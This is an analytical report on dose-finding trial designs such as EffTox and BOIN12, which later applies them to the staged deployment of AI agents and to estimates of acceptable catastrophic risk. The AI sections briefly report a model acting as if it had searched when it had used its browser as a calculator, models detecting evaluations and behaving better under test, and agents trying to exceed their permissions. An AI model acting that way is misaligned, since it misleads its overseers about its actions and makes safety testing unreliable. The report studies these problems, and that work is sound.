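Sun and colleagues compared seven designs on randomly generated drugs, which prevents researchers from hand-picking cases that suit a favourite design, but they discarded any drug for which the designs disagreed about the best dose. BOIN-ET defines the best dose as the most effective one within the toxicity limit, so every drug they kept fits that definition. For these drugs, each dose above the best one either breaks the toxicity limit or adds no efficacy. The comparison therefore tests how well the designs find an undisputed best dose, but not how they choose between more benefit and less harm, which is the main reason for using a trade-off.

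Their second set of simulations comes closer to such a choice. In a real trial of a cell therapy for multiple myeloma, 75% of patients responded at the second of four doses and 17% had toxicity. At the third dose, 95% responded and 33% had toxicity. Sun and colleagues simulated drugs with similar rates, making either dose 2 or dose 3 the best. When dose 3 was best and efficacy kept rising, BOIN-ET selected it in 68% of trials, BOIN12 in 66%, STEIN in 64% and UBI in 43%. When dose 2 was best, STEIN selected it most often, in 80% of trials. A team that already suspects which dose is best could, perhaps without meaning to, choose a design that is more likely to confirm its suspicion.

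The ranking also depends on how the best dose is defined. Shi and colleagues had earlier scored all the designs with the same utility table, and the two designs that already use such a table to assign doses, BOIN12 and uTPI, did best. When Sun and colleagues let each design keep its own scoring rule, STEIN moved ahead. Shi's team also tested only curves that peak or level off, and only drugs with an acceptable dose, so STEIN's weakness with drugs that lack one could not affect its score.

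Sun and colleagues left EffTox out of their comparison because earlier studies had found it less competitive, but some of those studies were the papers that introduced the rival designs. EffTox also performs badly when its contour is too flat, so it is worth checking which contour the researchers used before accepting a claim that another design beats it. A fairer test would have someone other than the designs' developers choose the scenarios before anyone knew the results, and would include drugs whose best dose is below the maximum tolerated dose.

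### Matchpoint's six scenarios

Brock and colleagues simulated Matchpoint, their leukaemia trial, with 30 patients in cohorts of three, starting at the third of four doses. They required at least 45% efficacy and at most 40% toxicity. The last column below, added for this report, gives the dose that a toxicity-only rule would select given the true rates.

| Efficacy at doses 1–4 | Toxicity at doses 1–4 | Correct decision | EffTox made it | Highest dose with toxicity at most 40% |
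|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 50, 60% | 3, 5, 10, 30% | Dose 4 | 76% | Dose 4 |
| 40, 60, 75, 79% | 10, 25, 55, 60% | Dose 2 | 60% | Dose 2 |
| 25, 40, 60, 60% | 10, 20, 38, 42% | Dose 3 | 73% | Dose 3 |
| 50, 60, 70, 80% | 20% at every dose | Dose 4 | 50% | Dose 4 |
| 5, 8, 20, 25% | 5, 8, 12, 14% | None | 51% | Dose 4 |
| 5, 8, 12, 25% | 60, 65, 70, 80% | None | 91% | None |

In every scenario where the drug has an acceptable dose, the best dose is also the maximum tolerated dose. The scenarios therefore show that EffTox works tolerably well, but provide little evidence on whether counting responses improves the choice of dose. Only the fifth scenario, in which the drug is safe but hardly works, separates EffTox from a toxicity-only rule. The toxicity-only rule would carry the drug forward, while EffTox stops the trial in about half of runs and recommends the top dose in 34%.

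In the second scenario, starting at a high dose exposed more patients to toxicity. EffTox treated an average of 17 of the 30 patients at dose 3, where 55% suffer toxicity, and recommended that dose in 35% of runs. Doubling the trial to 60 patients would have raised the share of correct recommendations from 60% to 80%, but the disease is too rare to recruit that many.

### Tables of the next dose

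These averages can hide strange decisions in individual trials. To find them, Brock and colleagues used dose-transition pathways, which are tables listing the next dose for each possible result in the next cohort. With four possible outcomes for each patient, a cohort of three has 20 possible results. Two cohorts have 400 combinations and three have 8,000, so the team seldom looked more than two cohorts ahead.

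The main example starts with the worst possible result, in which all three patients at dose 3 have toxicity and none responds. The next cohort drops to dose 2, and each of its 20 possible results leads to one of three decisions.

| Result in the second cohort, at dose 2 | Decision |
|---|---|
| At least one response, with or without toxicity (16 results) | Go down to dose 1 |
| No responses, at least one toxicity (3 results) | Stop the trial |
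| No responses and no toxicities (1 result) | Return to dose 3 |

A clinician might object to two of these decisions. If all three patients at dose 2 respond without toxicity, the design still moves to a lower dose, probably because nobody responded at dose 3 and so a smaller dose looks even more effective on the fitted curve. If the patients at dose 2 have neither a response nor toxicity, the next patients receive the dose that has just harmed all three patients who took it. The team can discuss such cases before the trial begins, when nobody is waiting for treatment. Brock and colleagues warn against adjusting the settings until every pathway matches the clinicians' instincts, since the model would then serve no purpose.

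The tables also help when results are late. In this example, a single response in the second cohort determines the next dose, regardless of the other two patients' results. The team can treat the next cohort before those results arrive, although it still needs them for later decisions.

The team studied the pathways and found that its first settings could end the trial too early. Matchpoint began with both cut-off probabilities at 0.05. After three toxicities at dose 3, the model gave dose 2 a 3.7% probability of meeting the efficacy minimum, so dose 2 was excluded. Dose 1 passed both tests, but the software did not allow the trial to skip dose 2 to reach it. Dose 3 passed the toxicity test with a probability of 5.1%, so close to the cut-off that small numerical errors sometimes excluded it too. The trial would then stop instead of staying at dose 3.

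With both cut-offs at the usual 0.10, the trial would have stopped every time the first three patients had toxicity and no response. Lowering the efficacy cut-off to 0.03 let it move to a lower dose instead. The team thought this worthwhile because three toxicities in three patients are still compatible with a true toxicity rate as low as 29%. But a lower cut-off also makes it harder to reject a drug that doesn't work. In the fifth scenario, the trial stopped about 30 percentage points less often than it would have with both cut-offs at 0.10.

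### When the same results give different doses

Brock and colleagues also found that EffTox sometimes recommended different doses after identical results, which they call dose ambivalence. Suppose that of the first three patients at dose 3, one responds, one has toxicity and one has neither. The software sometimes keeps the next cohort at dose 3 and sometimes moves it to dose 4. It approximates the posterior numerically, so its estimates vary slightly from run to run, and this can change the recommendation because the two doses have almost the same desirability after three patients. In another example, after 15 patients, the doses differed enough in desirability that the recommendation was practically certain.

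A more precise calculation would give a consistent answer, but Brock and colleagues point out that it would also hide how little the data distinguish the doses. They ran each calculation several times. When the answers differed, they looked at the full posterior for each dose's desirability and consulted independent clinicians and statisticians on the trial's steering committee. This is sensible, but it lets people who have seen the results choose the dose. A protocol could instead set a default, such as the lower dose, for when repeated runs disagree.

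### Early signs of efficacy

Matchpoint could use EffTox because both outcomes were known within eight weeks. In many cancer trials, efficacy takes much longer to appear than toxicity. In *Using circulating tumor DNA as a novel biomarker of efficacy*, Chen, Mozgunov and colleagues (2025) consider a trial that assesses toxicity after four weeks and efficacy after twelve. Waiting twelve weeks for each of ten cohorts would take more than two years.

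One proposal is to use circulating tumour DNA, fragments of a cancer's DNA that a blood test can detect. Doctors measure it from week 4. If the level is above a set threshold, the patient immediately counts as a non-responder and can switch to another treatment. If the level is low, efficacy stays unknown until week 12, and until then the patient contributes only a toxicity result. A low level never counts as a response, so the blood test alone cannot make a dose look effective. In simulations, adding this test to EffTox made trials finish much sooner and sometimes identified the best dose more often. It also improved the Wages–Tait design.

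The threshold will misclassify some patients. In an invented example, a drug helps 50 of every 100 patients, and a blood test flags 40 of the 50 non-responders but also 5 of the responders. Before week 12, the efficacy data consist of these 45 patients, all recorded as failures, and no successes. The model treats the missing results as uninformative, although 45 of the 55 belong to patients who will respond. An early decision therefore uses an efficacy estimate that is too low, and may move the next cohort to a higher dose unnecessarily.

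The final results correct most of this error. But if the five flagged responders have left the treatment, nobody will see them respond, and the recorded response rate will settle at 45% instead of 50%. Those patients also lose a drug that would have helped them. The opposite mistake, a low reading in someone who will not respond, only delays the correct result, because the doctors still assess that patient at week 12.

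The blood test would do the most damage if its errors varied with dose. For example, if an effective dose made dying tumours release more DNA for a few weeks, the best dose would produce the most false failures. A team could guard against this by keeping flagged patients under observation where possible and comparing their blood tests with their eventual outcomes at each dose. Brock and colleagues mention another way to save time, a late-onset version of EffTox that predicts missing outcomes from how long each patient has been observed. This version requires reasonable assumptions about when responses happen, but no blood test.

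### How often trials use these designs

By October 2016, statisticians seem to have written about EffTox far more than clinicians had used it. Brock and colleagues searched the medical database PubMed that month and found 54 articles that cited the 2004 paper. Of these, 36 were about methods, 14 were reviews, and four concerned a particular trial. Three of those four trials had used EffTox. The search is now ten years old and would have missed trials that cited only later papers on the method.

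Le Tourneau, Gan and colleagues (2012), in *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials*, had earlier reviewed the designs used in 84 first-in-human trials of targeted cancer drugs, for which the highest tolerable dose is least likely to be best. Of these trials, 49% used the 3+3 rule, 42% used accelerated titration, which moves through the early doses faster, and 7% used modified versions of the continual reassessment method.

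Khan and colleagues report that the obstacles they met when planning an EffTox trial included overcoming clinicians' preconceptions, getting them to agree on a contour, and educating the committees that controlled the funding. A team using the 3+3 rule doesn't need to agree on a contour, because the rule doesn't require them to decide how much toxicity to accept for a response.

### What the FDA asks for

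The US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods for drug trials in January 2026. It is not binding and may change. According to Mukherjee (2026), in *Bayesian Approaches in Drug Development*, sponsors should justify their priors, set success criteria in advance, and use simulations to show how the design performs. They should also document their simulation code, software versions and the random seeds that start each calculation. Recording the seed would let an inspector reproduce an EffTox recommendation, but it would not show which of two nearly equal doses is better.

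The draft's section on cancer dose-finding mostly covers designs that seek the maximum tolerated dose. It cites EffTox and BOIN12 as ways to find a better dose, but gives no standards for simulating or judging them. The FDA has declared BOIN, the toxicity-only design on which BOIN12 is based, fit for purpose, but neither EffTox nor BOIN12 has a comparable endorsement. Mukherjee notes that the BOIN decision does not extend to BOIN12.

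The draft describes limiting the chance of a false positive, typically to 2.5%, in trials meant to confirm that a drug works. Mukherjee argues that this is the wrong test for dose-finding. He wants the final guidance to call for measuring how often a design selects the best dose and how well it avoids overdosing, including in scenarios where the best dose is well below the maximum tolerated one and where no dose is acceptable. Of these two cases, Matchpoint's scenarios included only the one where no dose is acceptable.

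He also wants sponsors to report the random error in their simulations. If a result occurs in a proportion p of N runs, its standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / N)

The standard error of a simulated percentage is at most 1.1 percentage points for 2,000 runs and 0.25 points for 40,000. By that measure, the differences of several points between designs in the comparison by Sun and colleagues are too large to be random simulation error. They hold only for drugs like those simulated, though, and more runs would not make the scenarios more realistic.

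The FDA's August 2024 guidance on cancer dosages recommends comparing several doses in parallel, with patients assigned at random, and tracking how well they tolerate treatment over a longer period. A sponsor that follows it would use EffTox or BOIN12 to choose the doses for that comparison rather than a single final dose. *A Comparative Evaluation of Bayesian Model-Assisted Two-Stage Designs* (2025) simulates programmes of this kind, in which several doses advance to phase II and the best remaining dose goes on to phase III. Of 15 combinations of designs, it recommends TITE-BOIN12, a version of BOIN12 for outcomes that take time to appear, followed by a phase II design called TOP.

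## Working through an AI scaling step

To run an AI scaling step as a dose-finding trial, someone has to write the equivalent of a trial protocol that defines the dose, the cohorts, efficacy, toxicity and the time allowed for each outcome to appear. Only some of these have a reasonable counterpart in AI.

The example throughout is an invented company that sells other businesses an AI agent for office work. The agent can currently read a customer's documents and draft replies. The company can keep it at that level or take one of three steps. The small step would let the agent edit files. The medium step would also let it send messages and change software settings, and the large step would let it make payments without asking anyone.

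### Choosing the dose

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a system, is a natural candidate for the dose because it is a single number that developers know before training starts. The EU's AI Act uses it, presuming that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. But the same amount of training can lead to very different effects. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model below such a threshold may match one above it if it gets more computing power each time someone uses it, although many ways of adding that power stop helping after a point. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing training-compute rules and finds that none attaches any duty to computing during use. It still accepts thresholds as a first screen for models that deserve a closer look, which seems the right use for them.

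Measured capability is closer to what causes benefit and harm, but a developer can't set it in advance and learns it only after training. The scale is also hard to interpret, because nobody knows whether going from 60% to 70% on a test of hacking skill is as large a change as going from 70% to 80%.

Access is the most practical choice of dose, since a developer can raise it gradually and usually withdraw it. A protocol should distinguish giving the same agent to more customers, which is like enrolling more patients, from giving it more permissions, which is like raising the dose. The example uses permissions.

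On this view, a newly trained model is more like a new drug than a higher dose of the old one. EffTox's fitted curves can predict the effects of an untried dose only if the doses differ mainly in amount, but a new model can fail in ways its predecessors never did. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such failure at OpenAI, which it calls calculator hacking. GPT-5.1 began using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. A curve fitted to earlier models would have had no data on this failure. The decision to train a new model therefore has to rest on forecasts, and a trial can begin only once the model exists.

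### Cohorts and waiting times

In the example, a cohort is a group of businesses that use the new permissions for a fixed period before the company decides what to do next. Each cohort needs hundreds of businesses, because if 0.8% of customers suffer severe harm, a cohort of three has a 98% chance of including none of them. The company should draw the businesses at random from its customers, because those that volunteer early are probably better than the rest at supervising the agent.

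*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests a shadow deployment as a safer start for high-risk uses. The system runs beside the existing process, and staff record its output without acting on it. Limited rollouts can follow, with stopping criteria set in advance. A shadow deployment of the office agent would reveal a mistaken payment before any money moved. It would not show how much time the agent saves or whether staff would have caught the mistake.

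EffTox needs no control group, because investigators who see a tumour shrink by half can usually attribute the change to the drug. A company that saves staff time after giving an AI new permissions might have saved it anyway, so it needs a comparison group without those permissions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several problems that can distort this comparison. People in the control group may use AI on their own, effects may spread between colleagues, or the developer may update the model during the trial. The guidelines recommend fixing the model version and randomising whole groups where their members influence one another. They also advise treating each result as evidence about only the model version, tasks and kind of user tested.

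The waiting time has to be long enough for harm to appear. Thall and Cook allowed 48 hours in the stroke trial and two weeks in the graft-versus-host trial. Three months might be enough for the office agent, though a business can take longer to discover that someone has stolen its data. But Williams and colleagues analysed four model releases from a period of about eight months, and a developer working at that pace would replace a model before a year-long wait for its results was over.

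### What counts as benefit

Two studies of AI Consult, a medical tool, show that its measured benefit can depend on which efficacy outcome is chosen. The tool checks a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits to clinicians with and without the tool, 39,849 in total, at a chain of Kenyan clinics. The research team included staff of the clinics and of OpenAI, whose model the tool used. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. Patients' own reports showed no clear difference, with 3.8% of patients in that group saying they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group.

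*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reported a randomised trial of the tool with 103 clinicians at the same chain. Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes, and experts more often judged their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. But treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of patients whose clinicians didn't have the tool. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the tool's estimated effect was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

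The tool would have been a success if the protocol had defined efficacy as an appropriate treatment plan, but would have had no demonstrable benefit if efficacy had meant avoiding treatment failure. The company with the office agent could likewise count either the tasks the agent completes or the hours its customers save. Completed tasks are easier to count, but customers buy the agent to save time.

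Agweyu and colleagues concluded that the tool was safe, and reviewers traced none of the deaths or hospitalisations to it. These events were rare, affecting 14 patients in the group with the tool and 17 in the group without it. The trial had more than 9,000 patients, but its results are still compatible with anything from a 70% reduction in the odds of such an event to a near doubling.

Both studies also left a clinician in charge. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that a trial of this kind can show only that the tested combination of model, clinicians and workflow is beneficial, not that the AI would be beneficial on its own. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) discusses a study across sixteen Kenyan clinics in which the AI's guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, but clinicians did not reliably catch the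 remaining failures. In the example, the large step removes human approval for payments, so good results from the smaller steps would be weak evidence about how the large step would turn out.

### What counts as harm

A harm rate also needs a denominator, such as the number of conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) estimates that 0.076% of chatbot conversations have severe potential to distort the user's grasp of reality. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 conversations with this potential, which is not the same as 76,000 people harmed. The rates vary widely by subject. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to undermine the user's beliefs, values or actions, while conversations about software, about 40% of all use, had very little such potential. A scaling step that brings in different users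 can therefore raise the harm rate even if the system stays the same.

The company in the example counts outcomes per customer over three months. A customer benefits if it saves at least five staff hours a week relative to similar businesses in the comparison group. Severe harm means the agent causes a security breach, permanent data loss or a loss of more than $50,000, for the customer or anyone else.

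| Part of the trial | Stroke trial | Invented office agent | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | Units of the clot-dissolving drug | Permissions | Levels differ in kind as well as amount |
| Cohort | Three patients | Several hundred businesses | All of them use the same model |
| Efficacy | Blood flowing again at 24 hours, without toxicity | Five staff hours saved a week | Needs a comparison group |
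| Toxicity | Bleeding in the skull, another severe reaction or death | Breach, permanent data loss or loss over $50,000 | Rare, and may fall on outsiders |
| Observation period | Up to 48 hours | Three months | Some harm appears later |

### The invented decision

Suppose for now that the company knows the true rates for every option. Whoever takes the physician's role judges that a harmless agent that benefits 40% of customers is as good as one that benefits all of them but severely harms a share y*. The contour between these two points is straight, so p is 1 in Cook's formula. The table gives the scores for three values of y*. All the rates are invented.

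| Option | Benefit | Severe harm | Extra benefits per extra severe harm, against the option above | Score, y* = 2% | Score, y* = 1% | Score, y* = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 30% | 0.1% | – | −0.22 | −0.27 | **−0.37** |
| Small step | 50% | 0.3% | 100 | 0.02 | **−0.13** | −0.43 |
| Medium step | 70% | 0.8% | 40 | **0.10** | −0.30 | −1.10 |
| Large step | 85% | 2.0% | 12.5 | −0.25 | −1.25 | −3.25 |

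The best option is medium when y* is 2%, small when it is 1%, and hold when it is 0.5%. A straight contour sets a minimum number of extra benefits for each extra severe harm, which here is 0.6 divided by y*. As the fourth column shows, the small step yields 100, the medium step 40, and the large step 12.5. When y* is 2%, the minimum is 30, so the small and medium steps are worth taking but the large step is not. At 1%, the minimum is 60, and only the small step meets it. At 0.5%, the minimum is 120, and none of the steps meets it.

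Each decision applies over a fairly wide range of y*. The company should hold if y* is below 0.6%, take the small step between 0.6% and 1.5%, the medium step between 1.5% and 4.8%, and the large step above 4.8%. People who disagree about the exact value of y* may still agree about the decision, so it is worth working out these ranges before arguing over the value.

A ceiling on severe harm can change which option the company chooses using the contour. If the company keeps y* at 2% but excludes any option with more than 0.5% severe harm, it has to take the small step instead of the medium one. Among 10,000 customers, this means 50 fewer severe harms, but 2,000 fewer customers benefit. With y* at 1%, the same ceiling would not change the choice, because the small step already ranks higher under that contour.

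EffTox's rule against skipping untried doses would in any case stop the company from going straight from holding to the medium step. The first cohort would get the small step, and the company would then update its estimates for all four options.

### How many tests it takes

In reality the company would have to estimate the harm rates and show that an option plausibly meets its ceiling. The amount of testing depends on the limit and the cut-off probability. Suppose each test either produces a harmful event or does not, the tests are independent, and every harm rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely beforehand. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes this uniform prior as a common approach in safety applications. After n tests without a harmful event, the probability that the true rate is below a limit c is

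1 − (1 − c)^(n + 1)

The next table gives the smallest n that takes this probability above each cut-off.

| Limit on the harm rate | Harmless tests needed, cut-off 0.10 | Harmless tests needed, cut-off 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 298 |
| 0.1% | 105 | 2,994 |
| 0.01% | 1,053 | 29,955 |
| One in a million | about 105,000 | about 3 million |

With a limit of 1% on the harm rate, ten harmless tests satisfy the cut-off that cancer trials use, but the average estimate of the harm rate is still 1 in 12, or about 8%. A rule meant to give real assurance that the harm rate is below 1% has to use something like the right-hand column, which takes about 30 times as many tests.

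A developer could reduce the number of tests by starting from a prior under which harm is already unlikely. That may be reasonable if earlier versions of the system have a good record, but part of the evidence then comes from the prior. A prior equivalent to 298 harmless tests would pass the 0.95 cut-off before anyone ran a test. Statisticians usually give an EffTox prior about as much weight as data from one patient.

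These figures are also minimums. A single harmful event raises the number of tests needed to support a 1% limit from 298 to about 470, and an acceptable system can easily produce one. The medium step, for example, meets a 1% limit with severe harm in 0.8% of customers, but has only a 9% chance of getting through 298 customers without a severe harm. If the tests are live use, these harms happen to real customers.

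A strict limit on the harm rate can still permit a lot of harm when a system is widely used. If the rate is 0.01% per conversation, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day will cause 10,000 harmful events daily. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that testing for a target of one failure in a billion by sampling alone takes about three billion runs without a failure. It suggests using mathematical proof to rule out failure for most inputs and sampling only the rest. This could help with conventional programs, but researchers have no comparable proofs for a large language model doing open-ended office work.

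So far, the calculation assumes that testers recognise every harmful event. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for bounding the probability that the next session will produce a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The method updates the upper bound after every session, and the developer may stop whenever the bound is low enough, even though such repeated checking would invalidate an ordinary confidence bound.

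One test of the method used records of AI coding agents, sorted into 538 kinds of failure. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish, at 95% confidence, that the next session had less than a 10% chance of showing a new kind. Under the simpler calculation, 28 sessions without any failure would be enough for a 10% limit. The test needed many more because new kinds of failure kept appearing. Using an AI system to label most of the sessions cut the number that needed a definitive label to 896, but raised the total number of sessions to 8,943.

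### Why the tests count for less than their number

Tests of an AI system are rarely independent. A tester might write 300 scenarios and run 100 variations of each, for a total of 30,000 tests. If the model handles one variation safely, it will probably handle the others in that scenario safely too. With a correlation of 0.2 between tests of the same scenario, the usual correction from survey statistics divides the number of tests by 1 + 99 × 0.2. The 30,000 tests are then equivalent to about 1,400 independent ones, which is enough to support a limit of 0.2% but far too few to support 0.01%.

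Harms to customers are not independent either, because all customers use the same model. A rate of 0.8% could mean that about 80 of every 10,000 customers suffer severe harm in each three-month period. It could also mean that in one period out of 125 an attacker finds a flaw and severely harms all 10,000, while nobody is harmed in the other periods. The contour gives both cases the same score. In the second case, a harmless period with 10,000 customers counts as only one test. Drug trials rarely have this problem, since one patient's bleeding does not usually cause another's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers fear correlated failures among interacting AI agents, although there is little evidence so far.

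Tests can also be unrepresentative. Williams and colleagues give three reasons: test suites cover too few uses, testers deliberately pick difficult cases, and models can often detect that they are being tested. In one experiment, a detector based on GPT-5.2 classified transcripts by whether they came from an evaluation. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of standard evaluations as evaluations, along with 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, running more tests of the same kind will not correct the estimate.

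Williams and colleagues instead take real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counts the failures. Most forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, while the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute this mostly to differences between the simulated and real environments. On average, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but they were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half.

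Errors of this size would change the decision about the office agent, since doubling every harm rate has the same effect on the ranking as halving y*. A company with y* at 2% should take the small step instead of the medium one if the true rates were twice the estimates, and hold if they were four times the estimates. The forecasts also came from uses that earlier models already had, and Williams and colleagues warn against relying on such forecasts when a model gains new abilities to act. Each step in the example gives the agent a new ability of this kind.

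Another approach is to measure how close each test came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that a given query would produce a harmful answer if someone repeated it many times, then extrapolates from the most dangerous queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 produces harm once in 10,000 attempts, and the worst in 1,000 does so once in 1,000. These probabilities are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. The method assumes that it shrinks by another quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The worst query in 100,000 would then produce harm about once in 50 attempts.

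Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. These forecasts are useful for noticing a danger that ordinary tests would miss, but they are too rough for choosing between the small and medium steps. The method also assumes that real queries resemble the test queries and that attackers do not adapt to the system's defences.

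### Where the comparison breaks down

Thall and colleagues' illustration of EffTox used data from twelve cohorts. A company can repeat decisions about access fairly often, but new frontier models arrive more slowly. At the pace that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* expects, twelve generations would take 12 to 24 years. Each new model may also fail in its own way, so twelve generations would not be equivalent to twelve trials of one treatment.

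Scaling steps can also harm people who aren't customers. If the office agent leaks a business's records, the people whose bank details are in them, unlike trial patients, gave no consent and may have gained nothing. The contour doesn't distinguish between those who benefit and those who are harmed, so the 2,000 extra benefits from the medium step would count as compensation for the 50 extra severe harms even if customers got all the benefits and outsiders suffered all the harms. A protocol could record harm to outsiders as a separate outcome with its own limit and leave it out of the trade-off. The company would still have to find these people, which is harder than following its own customers.

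Some harms are too rare or appear too late for any cohort to reveal. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it, even with a perfect grader. Other harms, such as staff gradually losing the skill to check the agent's work, could take years. The company could instead record early warning signs, such as the agent's blocked attempts to exceed its permissions, which happen sooner and more often. These signs help only if they become more frequent as the real danger grows, and nobody can confirm that without seeing some of the harm.

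The most serious difference is that the worst outcome of a scaling step could be a disaster from which nobody recovers. EffTox protects patients by reacting to toxicity, so some patients have to suffer it before the design stops a trial. After an unrecoverable disaster, there would be no next cohort to protect. Until then, the record will show no such events, and it will be too short to be reassuring. Even if the risk were 10% at every step, the chance of completing twelve steps without a disaster would be 28%. Under the uniform prior, it would take 298 steps without a disaster for the probability that the risk is below 1% per step to pass the 0.95 cut-off. At one new generation every one to two years, that is three to six centuries. Any limit on this kind of risk therefore has to rest on other evidence, such as tests of what a system could do if it failed or someone misused it, and it has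 to apply before the contour is used to compare the options.

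## How much catastrophic risk a benefit could justify

Suppose a scaling step could lead to cures for most diseases but might also kill everyone. No trial can measure the risk of the second outcome, yet whoever decides on the step has to choose how much risk to accept. A philosopher and a few economists have tried to calculate the acceptable level, and their answers range from zero to 97%. Most of the difference comes from what they assume a good outcome is worth, whose lives they count, and whether waiting is an option.

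### Now or never

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die too. A superintelligence that served human goals might cure diseases and reverse ageing, so people could also die because it wasn't built.

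His first calculation gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. With superintelligence, he supposes that everyone would have the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If a launch has probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

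(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97%. If successful superintelligence gave people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33%. The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates without and with superintelligence, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life in each case. If life after the launch were twice as good, for example, the limit in the 60-year case would rise from 33% to 67%.

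Success gains 1,360 years and extinction loses 40, so in this calculation each percentage point of success offsets 34 points of extinction risk. That exchange rate follows from valuing the last of those 1,400 years as much as the first, and nobody chose it the way a physician chooses points on a contour.

Bostrom's 97% figure reflects only the interests of people now alive, and he leaves those of future generations for later work. He does not propose the figure as a ceiling, and he writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The paper's models of delay also give much lower figures.

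### What waiting is worth

In these models, researchers can make the system safer before launch, while people go on dying of other causes. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed fraction each year, which Bostrom converts to a continuous rate r. A fall of 10% a year makes r about 0.105. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes after

(1/r) × ln(p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁))

years, or immediately if this number is negative. The table applies the formula to his figures of 40 and 1,400 years.

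| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 18.0 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
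| **Highest risk at which to launch** | **69%** | **32%** | **19%** | **3%** | **1%** |

The relevant comparison with 97% is the last row. If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, a launch makes sense only once the risk is down to 19%. Suppose the risk is 50%. Another year of work removes about 5 percentage points. During that year, 2.5% of people die, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so waiting loses only about 1.25 points. As the risk falls, each further year removes less of it, and at 19% the gain equals the loss.

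Even 19% is probably too high under the model's own formula. In the model, the average of 40 remaining years comes from a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population each year. Most people are unlikely to die soon and much more likely to die in old age. Using the current death rate in the formula lowers the highest acceptable risk from 19% to about 6%. The rate will rise as people now alive get older, so the limit would be higher for a long delay, but the model overstates how many people die during a short one.

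Bostrom then adds several refinements. The next table follows one case through them, a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year.

| What the calculation counts | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Years of life, discounted by 3% a year | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Discounted years, with life twice as good after launch | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Discounted years, with life ten times as good after launch | 4.1 years | 32% |
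| Discounted years, twice as good, with each extra year worth less than the last | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further off it is. On its own, it favours waiting, because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would add. But if life after the launch is much better, discounting also gives people a reason to launch sooner. If life becomes twice as good, a 3% discount rate shortens the best delay from 9.2 years to 6.7.

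Even if life after launch were infinitely good, the highest acceptable risk in this case would be only 34%, and the best delay would be 3.6 years. A larger benefit justifies more risk, but it also makes a safe launch more important. An enormous promised benefit can therefore justify almost any risk when the choice is now or never, but not when waiting would lower the risk appreciably.

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after researchers have a system that is nearly ready to deploy, because they can study that system and use it to help with the work. His later models therefore favour reaching that point quickly and then pausing before wide release, often for some months or a few years.

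One of these models includes safety tests, which makes it resemble a dose-finding trial. The system's true risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, averaging 50%. A system with risk r fails a test with probability r. Ignoring safety progress between tests, one pass lowers the average to 20%, and one failure raises it to 80%. The decision-maker launches sooner after passes and later after failures. Adjusting the launch date this way is more sensible than fixing it in advance, but it assumes a test whose failure rate matches the risk of catastrophe, and nobody has such a test.

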